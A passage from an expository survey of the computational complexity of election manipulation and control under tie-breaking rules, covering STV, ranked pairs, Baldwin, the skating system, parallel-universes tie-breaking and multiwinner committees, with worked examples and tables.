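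More generally, if only the first k places on a ballot earn points and k is fixed, the manipulator can efficiently try every way of filling them. Trying them all is no longer efficient when k grows in proportion to log m, although Obraztsova and colleagues state that it is. With 1,000 candidates and ten approvals, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of candidates to approve, and this number grows faster than any polynomial in m. But it grows much more slowly than the number of truth assignments in a typical NP-hard problem, so an NP-hardness proof for such small k would be very surprising. The Borda proof extends to k-approval when k is at least some fixed power of m, such as √m.

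Because of the constructed rule, there can be no general theorem that Borda, maximin and Copeland stay easy for one manipulator to manipulate under every tie-breaking rule that is easy to compute. The construction is not evidence that a tie-break protects any real election. The number of candidates grows with the cube of the number of variables, so a formula with 50 variables needs 161,804 candidates. A formula with ten variables still needs 1,164, and a computer could check all 1,024 of its assignments immediately. The rule also gives candidates different roles, which no organisation would have a reason to do.

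Even a realistic tie-breaking rule can protect an election only when there is a tie. Obraztsova notes that a tie for the top score is unusual with many voters and few candidates. In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, the main results for large electorates hold under any tie-breaking rule, except for Copeland and Slater, which both ignore the margins of pairwise contests. Copeland scores are small numbers however many people vote, so ties stay common, and second-order Copeland can affect the result more often than a tie-break for Borda can.

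Conitzer and Sandholm proposed changing every election by pairing up the candidates and eliminating the loser of each pairwise contest before applying the original voting rule. This makes manipulating plurality, Borda, maximin and STV NP-hard for one manipulator. Their proof also pairs each variable with its negation, and the manipulator's ballot decides which of the two survives. Obraztsova and colleagues argue that adding a tie-breaking rule interferes less with the original voting rule, but can therefore stop fewer manipulations.

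### Tie-breaks that depend on the ballots

Even plurality can become hard to manipulate if the tie-breaking rule may also depend on the ballots. Obraztsova and colleagues sketch a proof in which the set of tied candidates encodes a formula and the manipulator's ballot encodes the assignment. Only first place earns a point, so the manipulator can order the other candidates to represent any assignment without changing who ties. This rule is as artificial as the previous one, and they end their paper by asking for natural tie-breaking rules that make manipulation hard.

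One rule that may be hard to plan for is to run the election again among the tied candidates. *Manipulation Complexity of Same-System Runoff Elections* (Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2013) reports that North Carolina and many districts in California do this when a plurality general election ends in a tie. The paper studies both this version, where people vote again, and one that reuses the original ballots with all but the tied candidates removed.

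Under half-approval, each ballot gives a point to the top half of the candidates, rounded up. Suppose the fixed ballots are b > p > a > c, a > b > p > c, a > p > b > c and a > c > p > b. Candidate a then has 3 points, b and p have 2 each, and c has 1. The manipulator ranks p first and has one more point to give, which cannot go to a.

| Manipulator's ballot | Tied for first place | Second count, same ballots | Winner |
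|---|---|---|---|
| p > c > b > a | p, a | a 3, p 2 | a |
| p > b > c > a | p, a, b | p 4, a 3, b 3 | p |

If the manipulator gives the point to c, b stays out of the tie, but p then faces a alone and loses. The manipulator has to bring b into the tie, which changes the second count from one approval per ballot to two. If ties were broken by a fixed order or by lot, bringing another rival into the tie could never help p.

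Fitzsimmons and colleagues prove that breaking ties with a second count changes manipulation from easy to NP-complete for half-approval with one manipulator and for veto with an unweighted coalition. Both results hold whether or not people vote again. The voting rules and the tie-break are natural, so they meet the request for realistic examples much better than a rule that encodes formulas. But plurality, which North Carolina and California use, remains easy to manipulate.

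Narodytska and Walsh, in *Manipulating Two Stage Voting Rules*, study elections in which a second voting rule chooses among the winners of the first. They find no general connection between the complexity of manipulating the combined election and the complexity of manipulating each round. Fitzsimmons and colleagues show that this is also true when both rounds use the same rule. They construct rules for which a second round makes manipulation easier, but they found no well-known rule with this property.

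### The skating system

Ballroom dancing breaks ties in several steps. In a final, each judge ranks the couples, usually no more than six, separately for each dance. The *skating system*, as Horn and colleagues formalise it for a single dance, begins like the Bucklin rule. It counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until a majority of the judges have placed some couple that high. The couple with the most such judges wins. If several couples tie for the most, the system adds up the placements counted so far for each of them, and the lowest total wins. If some are still tied, it includes the next place and repeats the same two comparisons among them.

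Suppose four judges rank three couples a > b > c, b > a > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. No couple has the three first places needed for a majority. Three judges put a in the top two and three put b there, so a and b tie under Bucklin. The skating system breaks the tie by adding up those top-two placements. The sum is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 for a and 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for b, so b wins with the lower sum.

Every winner under the skating system is also a Bucklin winner, so the extra layers only break Bucklin's ties. These layers depend on the ballots, as second-order Copeland does, and Horn and colleagues list the complexity of the single-manipulator problem as open. But the greedy algorithm solves it. We can give each couple a list of the place at which it reaches a majority, its support and placement total at that point, and its support and total at each later place. We compare the lists entry by entry,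 and the couple with the best list wins.

A couple's list depends only on its own places, so the order of the couples below it makes no difference. Moving the couple up on one ballot always improves the first entry that changes. The couple may reach a majority earlier, gain a supporter, or have a lower placement total. The skating system therefore meets both conditions for the greedy algorithm. Second-order Copeland does not, because a candidate's tie-break score depends on its opponents' other contests.

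For a coalition without weights, the question is still open. According to Menton and Singh, Bucklin is easy to manipulate in this case. But the skating system also adds up placements, much as Borda does, and Borda is hard for two manipulators, so the extra layers could plausibly make manipulation hard. The answer would hardly matter in an actual final, because six couples can be ranked in only 720 ways, and a computer can quickly check the roughly 62 million combinations open to three colluding judges.

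## Ties between rounds: STV, ranked pairs and Baldwin

The tie-breaking rules so far choose among candidates who tie for first place. When a voting rule eliminates candidates in rounds, ties for last place matter too, and breaking them "in p's favour" is ambiguous even if p is in the tie. We can save p by eliminating a rival, but whether p wins later may depend on which rival we eliminate.

Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia give a six-ballot STV election in which this happens in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. With one candidate renamed p, two voters cast a > b > p, and the other four cast one each of b > a > p, b > p > a, p > a > b and p > b > a. Each candidate has two first places, so all three tie for last.

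| First candidate out | Second round | Possible winners |
|---|---|---|
| a | b 4, p 2 | b |
| b | a 3, p 3 | a or p |
| p | a 3, b 3 | a or b |

If a is eliminated, both of a's ballots go to b, who then beats p. If b is eliminated, b's ballots split between a and p, who then tie in the final round. When a fixed order breaks ties by eliminating the lowest tied candidate, p wins under the order p, a, b but loses under p, b, a, so putting p first does not settle the outcome. Across the six possible orders, b wins under three, a under two and p under one.

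### Parallel-universes tie-breaking

Under parallel-universes tie-breaking, p wins if at least one way of resolving the ties elects it. All three candidates therefore win the six-ballot election. Under STV, we can reproduce any sequence of tie-breaking choices with a fixed tie-breaking order by listing the candidates in the reverse of the order in which they are eliminated. So p wins in some universe exactly when some fixed order elects it.

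Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia show that parallel-universes tie-breaking is the smallest extension of STV to tied elections that avoids sudden jumps. It allows a result exactly when arbitrarily small changes in the vote shares could produce that result without a tie. They report that officials usually eliminate all the tied candidates at once instead, which leads to "bizarre discontinuities". Suppose 40 voters put p first, 30 vote a > b > p and 30 vote b > a > p. Eliminating a and b together elects p. But if one more voter puts a first, only b is eliminated, and a beats p by 61 to 40. Likewise, if the extra voter puts b first, b beats p by 61 to 40, so p wins only if a and b tie exactly. Under parallel-universes tie-breaking, the winners of the tied election are a and b.

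A drawback of this method is that combining two groups of voters can allow final rankings that one of the groups rules out. The six ballots above allow every ranking except p > b > a. If the first two voters cast a > p > b instead, the six ballots allow every ranking except b > p > a. Together, the twelve ballots contain each ranking twice, so by symmetry they allow all six, including the one that each group ruled out. We might expect them to allow only the four rankings that both groups allow. Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia prove that no way of breaking ties under STV meets this expectation and also avoids sudden jumps.

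### When counting the votes is hard

Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia (2009) also state that deciding whether p wins under STV in some universe is NP-complete, though they leave out the proof for lack of space. In this problem there is no manipulator and every ballot is known and fixed, so the only question is how to break the ties.

*The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method* (Brill and Fischer, 2012) proves the same for ranked pairs. This rule goes through the pairwise contests from the largest margin to the smallest. It locks in each result unless that would create a cycle with those already locked in, and elects the candidate at the top of the final ranking. Contests with equal margins can come in any order. In the earlier three-ballot cycle, all the margins are equal. The rule locks in whichever two results come first and rejects the third, so any of the three candidates can win.

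The proof reduces from a version of 3-SAT in which clauses can have any length. As in the proof for second-order Copeland, each clause and each literal becomes a candidate, but here each literal also has a helper. The fixed ballots produce these results:

- each literal beats the helper of its negation by 4;
- each helper beats its own literal by 2;
- each literal beats the clauses that contain it by 2;
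- each clause beats p by 2;
- p beats each helper by 2.

All other contests are tied. For p to win, ranked pairs must reject every clause's victory over p, which it does only if that victory would close a cycle. The cycle must run from p to a helper, to the helper's literal, to the clause, and back to p. So for each clause, the rule must already have locked in a helper's victory over one of the clause's literals.

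It cannot do this for both x and its negation. The rule locks the margins of 4 first, so x is above the helper of "not x", and "not x" is above the helper of x. If both helpers were also above their own literals, the four candidates would form a cycle. Whichever helper's victory comes first therefore determines whether x is true or false, and p wins in some universe if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The contests that set the variables do not involve p, so putting p's victories early and its defeats late would not be enough to decide the election.

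Finding one parallel-universes winner is easy, because we can break the ties in any way and see who wins. Deciding whether a particular candidate p can win is hard. Deciding whether p is the *only* possible winner is coNP-complete, so deciding whether someone else can win is NP-complete.

These results affect the manipulation problem, because with no manipulators it is just the problem of deciding who wins. Brill and Fischer point out that earlier work had placed the sole-winner problem for ranked pairs in NP by assuming that the winners could be computed efficiently. Under parallel-universes tie-breaking, a coalition that knows the right ballots may still be unable to show efficiently that p wins alone. But ranked pairs can be hard to manipulate even when the winner is easy to compute. They report that the original hardness proof for a coalition that wants p among the winners also works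 with a fixed tie-breaking order, which makes computing the winner easy.

### A chair who breaks the ties

Parallel-universes tie-breaking also describes an election in which the chair may break ties however they like. Mattei, Narodytska and Walsh, in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?*, call this *control by tie-breaking*. The chair sees the ballots and chooses how to break each tie so that p wins. It is much more realistic to assume full information for the chair than for a manipulator, because the chair acts after everyone has voted.

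The chair's problem is easy for every scoring rule, Bucklin, maximin and Copeland, because the only tie is for first place and the chair can elect p exactly when p is in it. Plurality with runoff is also easy, since the chair can try each possible opponent for p in the second round. For a knockout cup, the problem is easy if each candidate enters the bracket once, but NP-complete if candidates can enter repeatedly and the bracket can have any shape.

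The chair's tie-breaking problem is computationally hard under Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score and recalculates the scores until one candidate is left. Manipulation by a single voter was already known to be NP-complete under this rule, by a reduction from exact cover, the problem about triples of objects also used for Copeland. Mattei and colleagues adjust the starting scores in that proof so that the chair's choices take the place of the manipulator's ballot.

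### How the chair's choices select a cover

The proof builds its scores from the pairs of ballots that Davies and colleagues used for Borda. Each pair puts one candidate a point above the average and another a point below it, and repeating the pair widens the gap. If either of the two is eliminated, the other returns to the average, however many times the pair was repeated. If anyone else is eliminated, the two keep their positions relative to the average.

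Suppose the objects are 1 to 6 and the triples are T₁ = {1, 2, 3}, T₂ = {4, 5, 6} and T₃ = {3, 4, 5}. Each object and each triple becomes a candidate, along with p and two others, b and d. Since there are 12 candidates, the proof repeats every pair in multiples of 12, and we can count 12 points as one unit. The links are:

- each object gains 2 units from each triple that contains it, and the triple loses 2;
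- b gains 1 unit from each object and 9 from p;
- d gains enough from everyone except p to produce the starting scores below.

The table gives the scores relative to the average if the chair eliminates T₁ and then T₂. Candidate d stays at or above the average throughout.

| Stage | p | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ | Each remaining object | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −8 | −3 |
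| T₁ and its objects are out | −9 | – | −9 | −7 | −8 | −6 |
| T₂ and its objects are out | −9 | – | – | −3 | – | −9 |
| b is out | 0 | – | – | −3 | – | – |

At the start, p ties for last with all three triples, so the chair has to eliminate one of them to save p. If the chair eliminates T₁, objects 1, 2 and 3 lose the 2 units they had gained from it, fall to −10 and are eliminated in the next three rounds. b loses one unit with each of these three eliminations. Object 3 was also in T₃, so T₃ recovers 2 units when object 3 is eliminated and no longer ties with p. The chair therefore cannot choose T₃ next, but can still choose T₂, which shares no object with T₁.

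Once T₂ and its objects are out, b has lost one unit for each of the six objects and ties with p. The chair eliminates b, which raises p's score to 0. T₃ goes out next, leaving p and d tied in the last round, so the chair can elect p.

If the chair eliminates T₃ first, objects 3, 4 and 5 are then eliminated. T₁ rises to −7 and T₂ to −5, while b falls only to −6 and the remaining objects stay at −8. This leaves p alone in last place with −9, so p is eliminated however ties are broken.

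The same holds in general. The chair can save p only by eliminating triples that do not overlap, and b falls to p's score only when every object is gone. So p can win if and only if the triples contain an exact cover.

The chair's problem is also NP-complete under Coombs' rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places. In the existing proof that Coombs' rule is hard to manipulate, the manipulator repeatedly decides which of two tied candidates is eliminated. Mattei and colleagues give these decisions to the chair and raise two candidates' starting last-place counts by one to replace the manipulator's remaining influence.

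### Why neither problem predicts the other

Nanson's rule resembles Baldwin's, but in each round it eliminates every candidate whose Borda score is below the average. Two candidates with equal scores either both survive or both go out, so the chair has no choice until the end. The chair's problem is therefore easy, although manipulation is NP-complete.

The reverse is true of a rule that eliminates half the candidates by veto and then elects the plurality winner. If ties follow a fixed order, a single manipulator can rank p first and try each rival in last place, because the rest of the ballot makes no difference as long as p survives the veto round. To show that the chair's problem is hard, Mattei and colleagues construct elections in which every voter vetoes the same dummy candidate. All the others tie, so the chair can choose which of them to keep. Choosing which candidates to remove so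 that p wins a plurality election was already known to be NP-hard.

| Voting rule | Chair chooses the tie-breaks | One manipulator, fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, maximin, Copeland | Easy | Easy |
| Nanson | Easy | NP-complete |
| Veto for half the candidates, then plurality | NP-complete | Easy |
| STV, ranked pairs, Baldwin, Coombs | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Mattei and colleagues say that the veto and plurality rule remains computationally easy to manipulate when ties are broken at random. This is correct only if random tie-breaking is limited to the final tie. If ties over who survives the first stage are also broken at random, deciding whether a given ballot gives candidate p any chance of winning is the same problem the chair faces, which is NP-complete.

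In that example, the chair breaks ties in only one round before the final, so the problem can be hard even when the count is short, but only if the chair has many candidates to choose from. If a rule eliminates k candidates by plurality and then holds a plurality election among the rest, the chair can try every possible choice when either k or the number of survivors is fixed. The problem is NP-complete when neither is fixed.

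### Equal treatment and easy counting

When ties are broken by a fixed order, the winner under STV or ranked pairs is easy to compute, because each tie can be resolved in only one way. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) reports that finding the winner is then P-complete for both rules. This means that efficient algorithms exist, but running them on many processors in parallel probably can't make them dramatically faster.

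However, a fixed order violates *neutrality*, the requirement that a voting rule treat all candidates equally. If two voters disagree about two candidates, the order alone decides who wins. Parallel-universes tie-breaking is neutral because it considers every possible order, but that also makes it hard to compute.

Brill and Fischer examine a compromise that breaks ties with one voter's ranking. If the count uses that ranking whenever a tie occurs, the winner is easy to compute. If it first finds all the parallel-universes winners and then elects the one this voter ranks highest, computing the winner is as hard as before. Both methods are neutral, because renaming the candidates also renames them on the chosen ballot, but both give one voter extra power. Drawing that voter at random restores equality among the voters.

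| How ties are broken | Equal for candidates | Equal for voters | Easy to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parallel universes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One voter's ranking, during the count | Yes | No | Yes |
| One voter's ranking, after finding all winners | Yes | No | No |
| A random voter's ranking, during the count | Yes | Yes, before the draw | Yes |

The last method satisfies all three requirements, but under it the same ballots can elect different candidates on different draws. It seems the most practical choice for an organisation that accepts some chance in its elections.

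*Voting in Parallel Universes* (2015) explores a rule based on how often each candidate wins across the universes. In the six-ballot STV election, b would win, because three of the six fixed orders elect b. The paper conjectures that counting these wins is #P-complete for STV, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Any such method also depends on how we divide the count into steps. Freeman and colleagues give conditions under which the division does not change who wins in parallel universes.

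### A rule that is easy in every universe

A rule of this kind can be both neutral and easy to count. *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2025) studies River, a close relative of ranked pairs. Like ranked pairs, River locks in results from the largest margin to the smallest and rejects any that would create a cycle, but it locks in at most one defeat for each candidate. The locked results always form a tree with the winner at the root.

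This restriction lets us follow all the universes together. Suppose the largest margin is 10, and x, z and d each beat y by that margin. River locks whichever of these results comes first and rejects the other two. The locked result may differ between universes, but y loses in all of them, and weaker defeats of y no longer matter. Under ranked pairs, y could have several defeats locked, and each could affect which later results would create a cycle.

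The algorithm by Döring and colleagues makes one pass through the contests and keeps every result that might be locked in some universe. A candidate then wins in some universe if it has no remaining defeats, or only defeats that a cycle could rule out. The algorithm takes polynomial time and can also produce, for each winner, a tie-breaking order that elects it. *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025), a thesis, gives another polynomial algorithm for River and reports that, when all margins differ, River takes time proportional to n² log n for n candidates, compared with n⁴ for a simple implementation of ranked pairs. However, River can elect a different candidate from ranked pairs, so adopting it means changing the voting rule as well as the tie-break.

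### Searching the universes in practice

Ties between rounds are common enough to matter in real data. Wang, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) found that 9.2% of the elections in PrefLib, a public collection of rankings from politics, sports and other settings, have more than one possible STV winner (*Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking*).

The search for all possible winners follows one sequence of tie-breaks to the end, then goes back to try the alternatives. It skips a branch if everyone who could still win there is already a known winner. Under STV, it can also skip any set of surviving candidates it has seen before, because the rest of the count depends only on who is left. There are only 1,023 possible such sets with ten candidates, but about a billion with 30.

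For STV, Wang and colleagues tested 10,000 randomly generated elections with 30 candidates and 30 voters, keeping only those with ties that simple pruning could not resolve. The search took 0.45 seconds on average. On 315 real elections with complete rankings, it never took more than 0.06 seconds. A general-purpose optimisation program averaged more than three and a half hours on 21 of the 30-candidate elections.

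Ranked pairs took longer, even with only ten candidates and ten voters. The best method averaged 2.9 seconds on the difficult random elections. It first tried 200 random tie-breaking orders to find likely winners, so the search could skip more branches later. Real elections with complete rankings took about 0.02 seconds on average, mostly because they had no ties.

Memory limited the searches to about 30 candidates for STV and ten for ranked pairs. Having more voters did not hinder the searches, because it makes ties less likely. Of the 136 political elections with incomplete rankings in the collection, 98.5% had at most 30 candidates. A chair could therefore usually work out in under a second how to exploit the ties in an ordinary STV election, despite the NP-completeness result.

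## Ties for the last seats on a committee

Every election so far has filled one position. When a hiring panel has three posts to fill, the simplest method is to elect the three candidates with the highest scores. A tie then matters only if it affects who gets the last seats. In *Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting*, Janeczko and Faliszewski (2023) found experimentally that ties between committees are quite frequent in elections of moderate size.

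### Safe candidates and boundary ties

Obraztsova, Zick and Elkind (2013), in *On Manipulation in Multi-Winner Elections Based on Scoring Rules*, give the example of three seats and four candidates with scores of 10, 10, 9 and 9. The two candidates on 10 are *confirmed*, because both get a seat however ties are broken. The two on 9 are *pending*, because only one seat is left. A fixed order gives it to whichever ranks higher, and a uniform lot gives each an even chance. In general, if s seats remain for t pending candidates, a uniform lot elects each with probability s/t.

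A manipulator's ranking of the candidates is not enough to determine which committees they prefer. Someone who ranks a > b > c > d might prefer a and d to b and c, or the reverse. Obraztsova and colleagues therefore give each candidate a utility, as is done when a lot decides a single winner, and add up the utilities of the committee's members. These sums cannot represent every preference. For example, a voter who wants at least one of a and b, and at least one of c and d, likes the committees {a, c} and {b, d} but not {a, b} or {c, d}. No utilities fit this preference, because both pairs of committees contain the same four people and so have the same combined utility.

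Suppose ten voters approve a and b and nine approve c and d, which gives the scores 10, 10, 9 and 9. One more voter, the manipulator, can approve two candidates and values c at 6, d at 4 and the others at 0. The last three columns show the manipulator's expected utility.

| Manipulator approves | Final scores of a, b, c, d | Ties favour the manipulator | Uniform lot | Ties go against the manipulator |
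|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and d | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 7½ | 4 |
| a and c | 11, 10, 10, 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| a and b | 11, 11, 9, 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

If the manipulator approves both c and d, all four candidates tie for three seats, which puts a and b at risk. This ballot is the manipulator's best in the first two cases. But if ties go against the manipulator, it elects a, b and d, so approving c and a is better.

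*Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections* (Meir, Procaccia and colleagues, 2008) uses this last convention, under which the tied candidates with the lowest utility get the seats. With one seat, this is the same as the sole-winner goal. The convention also allows a very short algorithm when voters have no more approvals than there are seats. The manipulator finds the score of the candidate in the last seat, which is 9 here, and approves their favourites among the candidates with exactly that score, up to the number of seats left for them. Any other approvals go to candidates with higher scores. Helping a candidate who is a point lower is useless, because that candidate can at best tie and then lose the tie-break.

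### One manipulator

The 2012 version of Obraztsova and Elkind's paper, written with Zick, gives an efficient algorithm for k-approval when ties are broken by lot, for any committee size. One ballot adds at most one point to any candidate's score, so it can affect the outcome for only three groups: the confirmed candidates with the lowest score, the pending candidates, and the losing candidates with the highest score. Candidates with equal scores have equal chances in the lot, so within each group the manipulator should approve those with the highest utility. The algorithm therefore only has to try each combination of approval counts for the three groups, of which there are at most (k + 1)³. Any spare approvals go to candidates who are certain to win or lose.

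Obraztsova and colleagues state that the same algorithm works for a fixed order. It needs a small correction, however, because it can miss the best vote. Suppose there is one seat and one approval to give, v and w have 5 points, x and y have 4, and the tie-breaking order is y, v, w, x. If the manipulator values x at 5, y at 4 and the others at 0, the algorithm considers approving x but not y. With the extra point, x would lose the tie with v and w, but y would win it. The problem is still easy because an algorithm for coalitions, described below, takes the order into account.

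For other scoring rules, the known algorithms are efficient only if the number of seats is fixed. When a fixed order breaks ties, the manipulator tries every committee and every way of ranking its members at the top of the ballot, then gives more points to the weaker of the remaining candidates. With 20 candidates, there are 6,840 arrangements to test for three seats and about 670 billion for ten. When ties are broken by lot, the algorithm tries every possible set of confirmed candidates and the places they might take on the ballot. It then arranges the other candidates much as in the single-winner case and looks for candidates worth adding to the tie.

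If every candidate is worth either 0 or 1 to the manipulator, an efficient algorithm can find a manipulation for any number of seats. Meir and colleagues proved this for ties broken against the manipulator, and Obraztsova and colleagues proved it for ties broken in the manipulator's favour. Their algorithm tries each possible cut-off score and lifts as many wanted candidates as it can to that score. They conjecture that the problem is NP-hard for general scoring rules when both the utilities and the number of seats are unrestricted.

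Meir and colleagues prove that manipulation is hard under cumulative voting, where each voter divides a fixed number of points among the candidates as they like. They reduce from *knapsack*, the problem of choosing items whose total value reaches a target without exceeding a weight limit B. Each item becomes a candidate whose utility to the manipulator is the item's value, and there are as many seats as items. Enough other candidates to fill every seat, all with zero utility, already have B points each. The manipulator has B points to give. The candidate for an item of weight w starts with B − w + 1 points, so it needs w more to beat them.

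This proof depends on ties going against the manipulator. If ties favored the manipulator, w − 1 points would be enough to elect the candidate for an item of weight w. With a weight limit of 10 and items of weight 5 and 6, the manipulator could then elect both candidates with nine points, although the items together weigh 11. Starting each item's candidate one point lower fixes this, much like the one-point repair for Borda.

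### What a coalition counts as favourable

Breaking ties in a coalition's favour requires some way of comparing committees on behalf of the whole group. Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier, in *On Coalitional Manipulation for Multiwinner Elections*, consider three measures:

- the *utilitarian* measure adds up all the manipulators' utilities;
- the *egalitarian* measure takes the utility of the worst-off manipulator;
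- the *candidate-wise egalitarian* measure counts each elected candidate at the lowest value any manipulator gives them, and adds these up.

The last of these suits a group of experts who are choosing investments and want to value each one at the lowest benefit any of them expects from it.

Suppose a, b, c and d tie for two seats. Manipulator 1 values them at 10, 9, 0 and 3, and manipulator 2 values them at 1, 0, 7 and 3.

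| Elected | Manipulator 1 | Manipulator 2 | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Candidate-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 19 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| a and c | 10 | 8 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| a and d | 13 | 4 | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| b and c | 9 | 7 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| b and d | 12 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| c and d | 3 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 3 |

*Optimistic* tie-breaking elects the committee that scores best on the coalition's measure, and *pessimistic* tie-breaking elects the one that scores worst. Here, the optimistic choice is a and b on the utilitarian measure, a and c on the egalitarian measure, and a and d on the candidate-wise measure. The pair a and b is also the pessimistic choice on the egalitarian measure, so the same committee can be the best choice on one measure and the worst on another.

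### When a fixed order can do the same job

In a one-winner election, a coalition that wants p needs only a fixed tie-breaking order with p on top. A fixed order also works if its members value several candidates, because each outcome is a single candidate and we can order the candidates by any of the three measures.

With several seats, this still works for the utilitarian and candidate-wise measures, because each candidate contributes the same amount whoever else is elected. In the example, the candidates contribute 11, 9, 7 and 6 to the utilitarian total, so the order a, b, c, d gives the optimistic choice and its reverse gives the pessimistic one. The coalition can work out this order from the utilities alone, before knowing which candidates will tie.

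No such order exists for the egalitarian measure. If c were not in the tie, the optimistic choice for two seats would be a and d, so the order would have to put d above b. If a were missing instead, the choice would be b and c, so the order would have to put b above d. The choice also depends on the number of seats, since among all four candidates d is the best choice for one seat but is not elected when there are two.

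The best choice for the last seat can also depend on the confirmed candidates. Suppose one seat is left, and a confirmed candidate is worth 10 to manipulator 1 and nothing to manipulator 2. The seat should then go to c. If the confirmed candidate is instead worth nothing to manipulator 1 and 10 to manipulator 2, the seat should go to a. Bredereck and colleagues prove that a fixed order cannot in general reproduce optimistic or pessimistic egalitarian tie-breaking unless it is chosen with knowledge of the utilities, the confirmed and pending candidates, and the number of seats.

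### When the favourable choice is hard to compute

Pessimistic egalitarian tie-breaking is nevertheless easy to compute. For each manipulator, we fill the remaining seats with the pending candidates that this manipulator values least. Of these committees, we choose the one that gives its manipulator the lowest utility. In the example, the worst pair for manipulator 1 is c and d, worth 3, and the worst pair for manipulator 2 is a and b, worth 1, so a and b are elected.

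Optimistic egalitarian tie-breaking is NP-hard, because the committee has to satisfy all the manipulators at once. The proof reduces from *set cover*, the problem of deciding whether a given number of sets from a list can together contain every element. Each set becomes a pending candidate and each element a manipulator. A manipulator values a candidate at 1 if the candidate's set contains the manipulator's element, and at 0 otherwise. The worst-off manipulator gets at least 1 exactly when the elected candidates' sets cover every element.

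For example, suppose manipulators 1 to 4 like x, manipulators 1, 2 and 5 like y, and manipulators 3, 4 and 6 like z. With two seats, electing y and z is the only way to give every manipulator a candidate they like. Electing x, the most popular candidate, leaves either manipulator 5 or manipulator 6 without one.

Breaking the tie can be hard even when all the ballots are fixed. If the number of seats is fixed, we can try every committee, but Bredereck and colleagues give evidence that the running time must grow steeply with the number of seats, even when there are few manipulators. The problem is manageable when there are few manipulators and few different utility values. For example, three manipulators with utilities of 0 or 1 can distinguish only eight kinds of candidate, so it is enough to choose how many of each kind to elect.

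### Finding the coalition's ballots

Bredereck and colleagues study elections in which every voter approves the same fixed number of candidates. For the utilitarian and candidate-wise measures, they give an efficient algorithm that works for optimistic, pessimistic and fixed-order tie-breaking. The algorithm tries each possible pairing of a last elected candidate and that candidate's score. Each pairing determines how many approvals every other candidate needs to win a seat.

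The coalition must then choose the most valuable set of candidates it has enough approvals to elect, which is a knapsack problem. The weights are small because no candidate can receive more approvals from the coalition than there are manipulators, so a standard method solves the problem quickly. The algorithm also checks that the coalition can place its leftover approvals without electing the wrong candidate. If each voter has as many approvals as there are seats, the manipulators can all cast the same ballot, and a faster algorithm works.

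For the egalitarian measure, finding the manipulators' ballots is NP-hard under every tie-breaking rule. The proof reduces the optimistic tie-breaking problem to an election with r manipulators. The fixed ballots give each pending candidate r + 2 points and each filler at most one, so the fillers can never catch up. The manipulators can give one approval to each pending candidate they want and the rest to fillers. This fills the remaining seats without a tie, so the problem is hard whichever tie-breaking rule is used. It is hard even under pessimistic tie-breaking, which is easy to compute once the votes are in.

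None of these measures guarantees that every manipulator gains. In another example from the same paper, two seats go to the candidates with the most votes, and each voter has one vote. The fixed votes are two for x and one for y. If the manipulators vote honestly, manipulator 1 votes for z and manipulator 2 for y. Then x and y win, which is worth 0 to manipulator 1 and 7 to manipulator 2. If both vote for z, then x and z win, which is worth 10 to manipulator 1 and 1 to manipulator 2. The total rises from 7 to 11 and the lowest utility from 0 to 1, but manipulator 2 loses 6. Manipulator 2 might still agree if manipulator 1 can pay compensation.

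Yang (2023), in *Complexity of Manipulating and Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, requires every manipulator to prefer every tied committee to the current winning committee. This ensures that the coalition benefits even if it does not know how ties will be broken. In one version of the problem, manipulators prefer committees with more candidates they truly approve. This version is NP-hard even under ordinary approval voting, where voters may approve any number of candidates.

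Yang reduces from the problem of deciding whether some k vertices touch every edge of a graph in which every vertex has three edges. Each vertex becomes a candidate, and each edge becomes a manipulator who truly approves its two endpoints. Four fixed voters approve k outsiders, who win by four approvals to three if everyone is honest. The manipulators can elect any k vertices by all approving them, but they all gain only if those vertices touch every edge. For example, if the graph has four vertices, each joined to the other three, the six manipulators can succeed with three seats but not with two. Yang designed the reductions to avoid ties, so the hardness also holds with a tie-breaking rule that picks one committee.

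### Committees that tie as a whole

The division into confirmed and pending candidates works only if each candidate's score does not depend on who else is elected. The Chamberlin–Courant rule for approval ballots instead chooses the committee that gives the most voters at least one candidate they approve. Suppose there are two seats, and one voter approves a and c while the other approves b and d. Four committees tie: {a, b}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {c, d}. No candidate is in all four, but we cannot fill both seats from a fixed order, because the order a, c, b, d would elect a and c, leaving the second voter without an approved candidate.

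Even deciding whether there is a tie is hard under this rule. Janeczko and Faliszewski reduce from finding an independent set of k vertices, as in the Copeland proof for a uniform lot. They add k new vertices, each joined to every original vertex but not to one another, so the enlarged graph always has an independent set of size k. It has a second one exactly when the original graph has an independent set of that size. Each vertex becomes a candidate and each edge a voter who approves its two endpoints, and extra voters bring every candidate up to the same number of approvals. A committee of k candidates then satisfies the most voters exactly when its members form an independent set, so there is a tie if and only if the original graph has an independent set of size k.

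A greedy version of the rule adds one member at a time, always choosing the candidate who satisfies the most new voters. This makes it easy to find one winning committee, but ties can occur in every round. Under parallel-universes tie-breaking, deciding whether a second committee can win is NP-complete, though Janeczko and Faliszewski give an algorithm that is practical for small committees. Counting the tied committees would help in drawing one of them fairly, but this is hard for both versions. Counting is easy when the seats go to the candidates with the most approvals. For example, if ten candidates tie for the last five seats, there are 252 tied committees.

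## Election control and coalition targets

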